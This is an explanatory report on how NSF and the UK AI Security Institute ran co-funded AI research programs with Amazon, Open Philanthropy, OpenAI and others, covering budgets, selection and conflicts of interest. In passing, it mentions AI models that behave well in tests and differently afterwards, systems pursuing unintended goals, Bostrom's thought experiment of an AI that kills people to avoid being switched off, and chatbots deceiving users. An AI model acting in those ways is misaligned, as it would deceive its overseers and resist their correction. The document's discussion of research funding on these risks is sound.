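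Weber told VentureBeat that the arrangement let Amazon "piggyback" on NSF's peer review, and that the company should simply give NSF the money. A donation would have removed Amazon's separate agreements with researchers, but it would not necessarily have kept the company further from the research. Intel and Capital One donated to NSF for the AI Institutes and had more say in choosing projects than Amazon did.

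Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, made the most developed case against the program in a comment in *Nature* in May 2019. Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes his central claim that companies' input is essential but they cannot keep their power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?* has the full text, in which Benkler argued that NSF was lending Amazon "the legitimacy of its process" and so weakening public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. Amazon was also paying little for this. Benkler put the whole $7.6 million program at 0.03% of Amazon's research and development spending in 2018, and Amazon was paying only part of it.

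Benkler acknowledged that Amazon had no say in peer review but objected that it kept "contractual, technical and organizational means" of promoting projects that suited it. He did not list these means, but judging by the 2019 terms, he may have meant Amazon's separate agreements, its offer of software and computing, and its advisers and internships. By 2021 NSF had cut back the offer of software and computing and left the rest mostly unchanged.

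He proposed instead that governments make companies put data into protected databases for independent, publicly funded researchers. This would give researchers access to data, one of the main things NSF hoped to get from a corporate partner, without making the company a funder. But it would need new legal powers, whereas NSF could start a joint program under its existing powers.

The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* reproduces a *Wired* article for which Amazon declined to comment. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* printed an email in which NSF defended partnerships with companies in general. NSF also said that the results would be open, researchers did not have to use Amazon's advisers, and Amazon would play no part in selection.

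Benkler had already conceded the point about selection. NSF's best argument was that many other agencies and companies had made fairness a priority and would benefit from the work. Brookings also reports that NSF chose fairness over other themes, such as trustworthiness. This makes it hard to argue that Amazon imposed a topic only it cared about.

The remaining issue is framing, since a researcher can study how to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone or ask whether the police should use it at all. The Intercept (2019), which listed the program among corporate efforts on "ethical AI", gave the example of encouraging police to adopt "unbiased" face recognition. Improving accuracy helps a company sell the product, while asking whether the police should use it could lose the company that market.

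The call's language about acceptance gives this criticism some support. NSF described the goal as AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", and Natarajan used the same phrase in Amazon's announcement. A study that advises a city not to buy a system works against that goal, even if the research is excellent. NSF assumed in its published goal that wider acceptance is good, though it could have written that people should accept AI systems when the systems deserve it.

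However, the reviewers had no instruction to reward acceptance. The three criteria NSF added for this program covered fundamental research that contributes to fairness, use in real systems, and evaluation. Suitable topics included accountability, statistical methods for detecting bias in deployed systems, and proofs that certain kinds of fairness cannot coexist, so a skeptical computer scientist had plenty to apply for. The requirement to embed innovations in real systems was probably a bigger obstacle to fundamental criticism than the language about acceptance.

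Brookings contacted some of the grantees, and none had concerns about how NSF chose the projects. This is fairly weak evidence, since grant winners rarely complain about the selection process. It would be more informative to ask researchers who were rejected, or who didn't apply because of Amazon's involvement.

### Research on Amazon's own products

None of the funders' descriptions of the 24 projects from 2021 and 2022 names an Amazon product as its subject, though several come close. CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021) describes work at Carnegie Mellon on the dialects and speech patterns that "bedevil today's smart speakers", which Amazon sells. A University of Illinois team planned to test how well speech recognizers work for people with regional accents, second-language accents or disabilities. Columbia researchers proposed algorithms to prevent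 discrimination in online pricing and advertising auctions, and Amazon runs a large advertising business. A Michigan State project used face recognition as its test case.

The Illinois project, for example, could be awkward for Amazon even though it isn't about Amazon. It included "black-box" tests, which need no access to a system's internal workings, so a journalist could run them on Alexa once the team publishes them. It also included "glass-box" tests, which trace a failure to particular speech sounds. These require access to the system's internals, so they are mainly useful to the company that owns it.

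It would be unfair to conclude that Amazon's money protected its products, because the project descriptions are short and a team may have tested an Amazon service without announcing it in advance. NSF also asked for fundamental computer science, which tends to favor new methods over audits of named products. But the best-known findings of bias in Amazon's technology, from MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union, came from outside the program and before it began, and nothing in the announcements suggests that the program later produced a comparable study.

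There is also little evidence that the partnership made Amazon quicker to use fairness research, as NSF had hoped. Brookings gives the example of Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, who was delighted to learn that an Amazon cloud service now included a fairness measure she had advocated. However, NSF accepted proposals only from US institutions, so Amazon apparently adopted her measure without this program's help.

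### After the last awards

NSF did not issue another call after 2021, and its page for the program is now labeled "archived". The last awards could run for up to three years, so most of the work should have finished around 2025 unless teams received extensions.

Todd Leen, one of the program's directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away" from the subject and that its computer science directorate would absorb the program's mission. Brookings expected that fairness research would then lose its own budget line and that NSF would stop reporting on the projects together. NSF could still fund as much of the research as before, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it did.

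NSF requires each grantee to write a short final report for the public and posts it online. Readers could start with those 34 reports to learn what the joint program achieved, but would need other sources to find out what Amazon paid toward each project and what its own agreements with the researchers required.

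## The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy on safe learning systems

In February 2023 NSF opened a joint program on AI safety with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommends grants to Good Ventures and other donors. Neither partner had an AI product to protect, but Open Philanthropy has firm views about which dangers from AI matter most, and the program gave it a chance to interest a whole academic field in them.

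NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a car whose vision software has learned to recognize pedestrians. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. Universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply, but companies could not.

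### How much the foundations paid

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total, and expected NSF to regrant it to researchers. The private money was therefore NSF's to award, as with Intel's donation to the AI Institutes but not Amazon's share of the fairness program. NSF's model acknowledgment for grantees fits this account, since it refers to funds "provided to the National Science Foundation by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures". The grant raises the same question about NSF's gift authority as Intel's donation did.

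Although the acknowledgment names two givers, Good Ventures probably did not pay anything beyond the $5 million that Open Philanthropy "recommended". Good Ventures regularly pays for what Open Philanthropy recommends. For example, both list, in almost identical words, a $309,441 grant to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings, and describe it as Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Coefficient Giving still compares the opportunities it offers outside donors with what Good Ventures' next dollar for AI safety would achieve. The $5 million is most likely the whole private contribution, which would put NSF's share of the plan at $15 million.

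### Where the call came from

The negotiations reportedly took about a year, so they would have begun in early 2022. NSF and the foundation have published very little about them. People involved in the program have described its purpose in rather different ways.

Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Michael Littman, who directed the division responsible for most AI research at NSF, told Federal News Network that the problem was how to build software that stays safe while it keeps adapting to new data. He compared this to bridges and airplanes, whose engineers must allow for metal fatigue. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which followed a meeting of the program's grantees at the University of Pennsylvania, instead cites the need for safety in robotics and other autonomous control systems as the catalyst.

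NSF was already considering AI safety before Open Philanthropy became involved, and in 2022 it held a workshop on safety and trust in AI. According to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, the event was meant to bring together machine learning researchers and specialists in programming languages and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving what a program can and cannot do. It's unclear whether the workshop led to the call.

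### Whose interests the wording reflects

Some phrases in NSF's call for proposals sound like Open Philanthropy. NSF began by noting that AI systems are growing rapidly in size and acquiring new capabilities. It wanted to prevent behaviors that included "competently achieving unintended objectives", in which a working system skillfully does something that nobody wanted. This is a central worry of people who study advanced AI.

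*Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025) describes how Littman asked an image generator for a globe made of paper clips to decorate his bare office at NSF. He was joking about a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system whose only aim is to make paper clips kills everyone who might switch it off.

NSF also invited research on "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", to find behavior that external testing would miss. This field, called interpretability, matters to people who worry that a model might behave well in every test and differently afterwards, because more tests of the same sort would not rule that out.

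Other parts of the call belong to an older engineering tradition. Every applicant had to define safety for the whole system in plain English, list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, and propose an automated or partly automated way to check its safety. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation. Larger projects also had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

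For a small drone, an engineer can do all this. The safety property might be that the drone never hits the ceiling. The engineer writes down the set of safe positions and speeds, assumes that gusts never exceed a certain strength, and proves that a drone that starts inside the set will stay inside it. Control theorists, who study how to keep machines on course despite disturbances, call such a set "forward invariant". Nobody knows how to write down an equivalent set for a chatbot, because honesty is not a region of space with a boundary. NSF softened the demand by conceding that checking every possible input might be impossible and by accepting empirical evidence as well as proofs. Even so, applicants who already worked on drones, cars and power grids could fill in the required sections most easily.

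NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. People who worry about advanced AI would welcome this rule, since they often fear that safety money will pay for more powerful models. But a project with a genuine safety method still qualified, even if the method would also help developers build more capable systems.

Research on securing systems against adversaries was also out of scope, so a team could not propose to study how malicious users bypass a chatbot's safeguards with prompts. This exclusion probably came from NSF, which had other programs for problems in AI and computer security, as Littman mentioned in the same interview. What Coefficient Giving would have gained from it is less clear, because it counts tests of models' biological and cyber risks among its own successes. Even so, when the grantees met in 2025, one of their four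 working groups discussed attacks and defenses.

All these attributions are guesses based on the wording, since neither side has published a draft. They suggest a bargain in which Open Philanthropy got its concerns into the description of the problem, while NSF's established fields largely determined what a proposal had to look like.

### What the foundations could observe

NSF alone ran the review and chose the projects. The foundations could "only observe the review process". Under the rules, NSF gave them access to proposals, panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names, and told grantees that it would pass on their annual and final reports. Amazon had received none of this, and Intel and Capital One had to wait until the AI Institutes panels had finished. Unlike those two companies, the foundations had no stated right to comment.

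NSF barred the foundations' employees from taking any part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This was stricter than the Amazon rule, but it did not cover people the foundations only funded, so a researcher who relied heavily on Open Philanthropy grants could still compete. The foundations also got no license to the grantees' inventions.

NSF tells the public which teams won funding, but an observer also learns which teams were rejected and why. A proposal for this program contained up to 15 pages on work the team had not yet done, with a list of everyone involved. In the reviews, experts explained what they thought was wrong with it.

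Open Philanthropy also funds academic researchers directly, outside the NSF program. Ohio State University shared one of the program's first awards. In 2025, the university's data analytics institute announced that the computer scientist Huan Sun had won two grants from Open Philanthropy's own call for technical safety research (TDAI, 2025). One funds a study of AI agents that act against a user's intentions even when nobody is trying to trick them.

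Suppose a professor asks NSF for $800,000 to study the internal workings of language models, and the panel finds the plan too speculative. A year later she applies to Open Philanthropy, whose staff may already have read the first version and the criticisms of it. This might help her, since foundations often take risks that a panel won't, and such a funder would like to find good proposals that were rejected. Or it might count against her without her knowing. She did at least know that the foundation could see her proposal, because NSF announced the arrangement in the call for proposals.

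The reviewers' position is more awkward. NSF removed their names from the written reviews, but anyone who observes a panel discussion hears who says what. A reviewer who hopes for funding from the foundation may be less critical of the kind of work it favors, even if the observer says nothing. NSF may have guarded against this, but the call doesn't mention any precaution. The call also doesn't limit what the foundations could do with the information, though their private agreement with NSF may do so.

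There seems to be no public evidence that Open Philanthropy misused anything it saw, and it had a fair reason to look. It was paying a quarter of the cost without a vote, and it could hardly decide whether to pay again without knowing what sort of proposals the money attracted. A company in the same position would be more worrying, because it could learn what its critics planned to test. NSF could still have reduced the risk by letting applicants decide whether Open Philanthropy could see their rejected proposals, much as it let some AI Institutes applicants refuse a partner's money.

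### What the program funded

In the first round, NSF announced 11 projects and $10.9 million in funding, slightly more projects and money than it had planned. The awards were public by December 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported that faculty at the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory had won two of them. All the winners were universities except one, which was a university's research institute.

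| Subject | Number | First-round projects |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 6 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia; Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin–Madison |
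| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |

The largest group of projects continues older work fairly directly. The Illinois and South Carolina team, led by the mechanical engineer Naira Hovakimyan according to Tucker, promised "guaranteed tubes" and a system called Data-enabled Simplex. In control theory, a tube is a region around a planned path that the machine provably won't leave. Simplex is an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complicated one goes wrong. The new part is letting the machine learn while these protections hold. Virginia's team planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a method that would give both a yes-or-no answer on safety and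 a numerical measure of it, for hazards such as hitting a cyclist.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is closer to the foundation's concerns. The Michigan team chose a version that learns the whole range of possible outcomes instead of just the average. If one route is usually a minute faster but occasionally makes a robot fall down the stairs, it may still have the better average, but the full range shows the risk of a fall. This helps when the designers have specified the right goal, but it helps less when the system has learned the wrong goal and pursues it well.

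Harvard's project on the near-term and long-term safety of generative AI is probably the closest to the foundation's concerns. The team wanted mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The team from UCLA and Illinois planned to check and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate their output step by step, and mentioned alignment with human values. None of NSF's 11 summaries mentions inspecting a model's internal logic, although the call had invited such work.

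The engineering projects are arguably more relevant than their subjects suggest. Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project, for instance, uses conformal methods, which use a sample of past errors to calculate a margin around a prediction that will contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This works whatever model made the prediction, so the same technique can be applied to a robot's camera or a language model. In its basic form, however, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and the most serious fears about advanced AI concern situations unlike any in the tests. The Wisconsin project, on recognizing data from outside the normal range, addresses part of that problem.

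The second round seems to have had no comparable announcement, so its total and full list of awards are unclear. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* confirms that NSF selected investigators in 2024 as well as 2023, and universities have announced some awards that are not on the first round's list.

*Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 project by Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois. They wanted measures of a language model's reliability that a computer can calculate from its output, without people labeling each answer. One part of the project is called "alignment safety", but it mainly concerns false or misleading answers. A false answer can harm a patient, but this is a much more ordinary risk than the "worst-case risks" that Coefficient Giving says it wants to reduce.

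A professor of aerospace engineering at Georgia Tech received $400,000 for a framework built on control theory and formal methods, according to the university's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Xi Peng's group at the University of Delaware apparently won an award for work on autonomous vehicles, but its project page, *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, lists papers on the broader question of whether a model reaches correct predictions for the right reasons. Sorting projects by title can therefore understate their relevance to the foundation's interests.

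Overall the match looks loose. The workshop's organizers noted that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by computers), so they invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. Open Philanthropy may not have minded the mismatch. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the field as "nascent" when the organization entered it, and a funder in that position might reasonably pay to bring in engineers who are used to proving that things are safe. Creating a community of researchers was also one of NSF's aims for the program.

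### After the second round

Neither NSF nor the foundation seems to have published an evaluation of the program. In its call for proposals, NSF wrote that the program would succeed if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable environments and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. That is an ambitious goal for $20 million. In 2025 the workshop's participants still thought that complex AI models had no safety guarantees, and that formal verification struggled with large systems and with properties that depend on meaning. But most of the projects were then only a year or two old. The shorter ones from the first round should end around late 2026, and some from the second could run until 2028.

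The participants wanted the government to fund more of this research. They argued that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. The argument is reasonable, though it comes largely from people who would receive the money.

NSF has archived the program's page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, and seems not to have issued another call. It gave no public reason and may not have needed one, because the original call covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024. Still, the grantees' report refers to the "first two iterations" of the call, which suggests that some of them expected a third.

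The dates make the change of government in January 2025 a poor explanation for the lack of a third round. The last deadline was in January 2024, so a third annual round would have needed a new call during 2024, while Biden was still president. The new administration may have made a later revival harder. President Trump soon revoked the Biden administration's order on safe AI, and Littman told Baek that something his colleagues had spent about two years following up was "more or less taken off the table". A hiring freeze also meant that NSF could not replace Littman when he left in summer 2025. NSF had not given up on philanthropic partners, since the Federation of American Scientists included AI among the fields for new partnerships after the September 2025 summit.

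Zhao and Zhang told Adams that they planned to ask NSF for further support when their grant ends. Because the program has closed, they will have to compete in NSF's general programs or look for a private funder. If they apply to Coefficient Giving, its staff may already have read their project reports.

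## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, eighteen months after the last deadline for NSF's program on safe learning systems. The British fund is bigger and has many more funders; the institute lists fifteen partners, four of them technology companies. Funders also have a larger role in choosing projects than NSF gave Amazon or Open Philanthropy.

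### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund started with "over £15 million", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, or £15.9 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Researchers could win free computing and grants of up to £1 million, and startups could get venture capital.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares that sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. At about $20 million, the new fund was a substantial addition. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that joined the fund as a partner, was already putting £59 million into its own safety program.

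In February 2026 the institute announced six new partners and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the increase. The institute has not said who provided the rest.

| Partner | Kind | Contribution | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government (host) | Cash and staff time | None |
| UK Research and Innovation | Government | Not specified | None |
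| ARIA | Government | Not specified | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | Government, through a charity | Cash for Canadian research | Up to CAN$1 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute (from 2026) | Government | Not specified | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Computing, according to press reports | None |
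| OpenAI (from 2026) | Company | Cash | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Microsoft (from 2026) | Company | Funding of an unspecified kind | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation | Not specified | None |
| Halcyon Futures | Nonprofit | Not specified | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (from 2026) | Philanthropic fund | Not specified | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy (from 2026) | Nonprofit intermediary | Helps administer OpenAI's grant | None |
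| Safe AI Fund | Investor | Probably venture capital | None |
| Sympatico Ventures (from 2026) | Investor | Probably venture capital | None |

Only three of the contributions have a published value, and one of those, Amazon's cloud credits, may not be part of the £27 million. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists the credits as an addition to the original £15 million, but the Canadian government includes Amazon among the investors behind that sum. The published values add up to about £11 million of the £27 million if the credits count, and only about £6 million if they don't. With the credits included, Amazon and OpenAI account for up to 39% of the fund. The British government has not published its own share, so outsiders can't tell whether taxpayers are paying for most of the program.

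Anthropic's contribution is also unclear. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* and Transformer both reported that Anthropic would supply computing, but the government's launch announcement mentioned only Amazon's credits. The UK AI Security Institute now offers researchers cloud computing and "API credits", which pay for queries to a company's AI model over the internet. At least one partner or supplier is therefore probably providing access to models, but the institute doesn't name it.

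### Awarded or available

Official statements differ on whether the institute has awarded the £27 million or only made it available. In February 2026 the UK government described the money as "now available" and said a second round would open that summer, which suggests that some of it was for later projects. By August the institute said on its website that it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round.

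The later figure is plausible, since it works out at about £450,000 per project, well within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI also described its money as paying for more projects in the round then under way. The partners had probably pledged the £27 million by February, and the institute has since committed all of it. Much of the money was probably still unspent in August, though, because the institute normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones.

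### Money for Canadian and Australian researchers

Canada's contribution is reserved for its own researchers. Davidson wrote for CIFAR that it is "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". In February 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Canadian projects that would draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Each receives CAN$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, and CIFAR may extend the funding for a second.

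The first year costs CAN$660,000. Extending all four projects for a second year would bring the total to CAN$1.32 million, so CIFAR would have to spend more than the promised $1 million or extend only some of them. Three of the four lead researchers hold AI chairs from CIFAR, so the partnership seems to have mostly given more money to people the charity already supported.

The arrangement is fairly generous to Canada. Its researchers get computing and expert advice from the wider coalition and can also win money from other partners, while Canada's own funding stays in the country. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, received one of the 60 grants, which is not among CIFAR's four grants.

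The Australian AI Safety Institute seems not to have published how much it gave or whether the money is reserved for Australians.

### How the institute chose the projects

The UK AI Security Institute's own research agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, divides the field into two problems. AI control is about preventing a system from causing harm even if it tries to, and alignment is about designing systems that don't try to. The agenda then lists questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that an economist or a mathematician can go straight to the relevant part.

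The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. There seems to be no public account of what they contributed to the agenda, or whether Anthropic and Amazon commented on it before the launch.

Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it received more than 800 of these from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It checked that applicants were eligible and financially sound, then passed the applications to "research sponsors", experts who judged them for the institute and later advised the applicants.

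The sponsors used five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants that an actionable proposal has tangible outputs, and that they should consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs". Like a similar requirement in NSF's fairness program, this criterion risks putting a purely critical study at a disadvantage. However, the institute told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, and the winning projects include a good deal of mathematics and economics, so reviewers can't have read the criterion very narrowly.

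The published timetable left one week between the September 10 deadline and the announcement of the shortlist. If the institute kept to it, the sponsors reviewed more than 100 applications a day. The institute says that it assessed every submission, but sponsors working at that speed would find familiar ideas easier to appreciate than unfamiliar ones, which matters because the fund set out to attract people from outside the field. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback.

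Each of the 101 shortlisted teams then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve its plan and budget. The sponsors took no part in the final assessment. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's answers to applicants' queries, explains that the institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favor a proposal one has helped to write.

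Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a board made the final decisions. The institute says the 60 winners work in fields from learning theory to cognitive science. The UK government says they come from eight countries, compared with 42 for all applicants. About 59% of the shortlisted teams and at most 7.5% of all applicants won a grant.

### What funders may see and decide

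The institute told applicants that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", with no exception for companies. Neither Amazon nor Open Philanthropy had this power in NSF's programs.

There are sensible reasons for such a rule. CIFAR has to know which applicants are Canadian, and investors need to examine a startup before buying shares in it. Some partners also make awards under their own agreements, as the Simons Foundation did with NSF, and need to know about the projects they fund. But the institute could have met these needs by showing CIFAR only the Canadian applications and investors only those from startups. Under the rule as written, Anthropic could also score a proposal to test its own safety methods.

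Applicants had to let the institute "and partners" process the data in their forms. A company with its own alignment researchers could therefore have learned what more than 800 other teams wanted to work on, including ideas the institute turned down. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Anthropic read or scored any applications, and the institute has not published which funders did.

OpenAI has promised not to influence the selection, which is the clearest assurance from any partner. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* adds that the company's money will only pay for additional projects that reviewers have already vetted. The dates support this, since applications closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant and the institute had planned to make its decisions by mid-November. At the average grant of about £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about twelve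 projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

OpenAI's promise covers only the current round, and the company could change it for its next donation. The institute could make the promise binding by barring companies from reviewing applications, but there seems to be no such rule. OpenAI also didn't say whether its staff had seen any proposals.

OpenAI gives reasonable grounds for wanting independent research. Its own teams concentrate on work that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing, and it thinks outsiders have an advantage in conceptual and theoretical work. It also wants some researchers to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. By this reasoning, OpenAI gains by leaving the researchers alone, because research that followed OpenAI's plans would duplicate what the company already does.

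### Terms on publication and inventions

A researcher's obligations depend on which partner pays. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has a standard agreement. The institute's *How to apply* says that applicants can't negotiate it. DSIT publishes the agreement but warns that it covers only the projects DSIT funds, and that other partners may use different terms. None of the companies seems to have published its own agreement.

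The institute told applicants that they would own their inventions but must grant "the Alignment Project" a free, worldwide license that it can sublicense to others. Amazon received a similar license in the fairness program, but the Alignment Project is a coalition, and the institute's answer doesn't specify which members hold the license. If all of them do, every company in the coalition can use the inventions for free. If only DSIT does, it could still sublicense them to a company.

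Two applicants asked at a public webinar whether they would need the funders' approval to publish. One was worried because there seemed to be "multiple funders in the background". The institute replied that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of the money, and that researchers should check a funder's requirements before releasing results.

That answer allows for the delays that safety research sometimes needs, but it sets no time limit and doesn't rule out a veto. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to spend weeks on a proposal without knowing who would fund it, and therefore what that funder would require.

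Startups may face tighter restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute warned that commercial or sensitive information could limit what a venture-backed project publishes, and it told for-profit applicants to expect extra terms from the funding partners. Investors receive shares in the company, so they gain directly if it keeps a useful method secret. One reason for involving investors is UK subsidy law, under which a business that had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years might not be eligible for another. The institute has not announced how many startups received investment, or from whom.

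### Advisers with interests in the outcome

The institute addresses conflicts of interest in one sentence of its answers, promising to consider them from the first review onward "to ensure fair assessment". It doesn't explain there what counts as a conflict, who has to declare one, or whether the rule covers funders and advisers as well as reviewers. There also seems to be no public rule on when an adviser must step aside.

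Several advisers have interests that make such a rule useful. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, according to Transformer. The British government's list of advisers gives only his university post. OpenAI was not yet a partner, so the overlap may not have seemed important. Once OpenAI joined, one of its directors was helping to guide a fund it paid into.

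Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, advises the fund and founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that won a grant from it. The institute presented LawZero's project as one of three examples from its portfolio and named Bengio as the founder, but did not mention that he advises the fund. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests.

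None of this shows that anyone behaved improperly. The advisers' stated task is to guide the fund's direction, and the institute doesn't list them among the people who chose the grants. LawZero could well have won on merit, given Bengio's standing in the field. But an adviser can help an applicant without voting, by encouraging the institute to prioritize the applicant's specialty.

The institute would also struggle to find advisers with no such ties. AI safety is a small field, and most of its leading researchers work for a developer, run a research group that needs money, or have close colleagues who do. Excluding them all would deprive the fund of their expertise. The fund would lose much less expertise if it published each adviser's interests and kept advisers out of discussions of their own organizations.

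### Doubts about the companies' role

When the fund launched, City AM wrote that its heavy reliance on corporate partners "raises further questions about independence". It pointed out that the institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements, without direct access to the models' parameters or training data. Unnamed critics told the newspaper that the system "lacks teeth".

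City AM's report has weaknesses. It did not name the critics, and it wrongly described UK Research and Innovation, a public body, as an industry player. Much of its complaint concerns model testing, for which the institute would need the companies' cooperation anyway. The case has since become stronger in one respect. OpenAI has joined Anthropic among the partners, so two of the three developers the newspaper named now support a fund run by the institute that tests their models.

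In a reply quoted by City AM, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called alignment research "a global public good" that needs international collaboration. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it leaves open whether the companies should be among the funders. The institute doesn't seem to have directly answered the point about independence. Its best defense is probably the separate expert panel, which would be more convincing without the rule that lets funders do their own scoring.

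The type of research funded makes some forms of interference less likely. OpenAI has little reason to suppress a theorem about how AI systems learn, because it doesn't make any particular company look bad. A study of how often one company's chatbot deceives its users would test the fund's independence more. Such a study could have qualified for funding, since the institute invited research on new threats as well as on defenses.

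Benkler's objection to the Amazon program, that a company can influence how researchers frame a problem, applies more clearly here. Both of the fund's central questions are about how to make advanced AI systems safe, on the assumption that someone will build them. It would have been hard to fit a study of whether companies should stop building such systems until they can be made safe into this agenda, although the institute was willing to consider policy research that matched its priorities. The government has its own reasons for this framing. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The government might therefore have chosen much the same questions without any company's money.

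### The second round and the new nonprofit

The second round did not open in the summer of 2026, although the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August the institute expected to offer other academic grants instead, and it gave no reason. If the first round used up the whole £27 million, a second would have needed new pledges, but the institute's list of partners had not grown since February.

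The Alignment Project has produced few results so far. The institute recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it was funding them directly, so the longest could run until 2028. It requires every team to submit a final report but has not promised to publish the reports.

Geoffrey Irving, the scientist most closely associated with the fund, has also left the institute. He was its chief scientist and spoke for it at the fund's launch. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit. He praised the institute and called the job his favorite so far. Tom Reed, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in June 2026, introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of the new organization, Resolution.

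Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another research group. The institute had offered its grantees continuing support from the alignment team, so the departures may leave some grantees with less help. The departures may also have made a second round harder to run, but neither Irving nor the institute has linked the two.

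The new organization, Resolution, has far more money than the Alignment Project. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, so the base grant alone is about three times the size of the British fund. Resolution plans to use the money for theoretical and experimental research, with AI systems doing a growing share of the work, and will give a small part of it to researchers elsewhere.

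Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its winners almost seven months after its launch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Alignment Project, because Coefficient Giving was backing one team led by a well-known scientist, while the institute ran an open competition with hundreds of applicants. But researchers who think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, as Resolution's do, have a reason to prefer the faster route.

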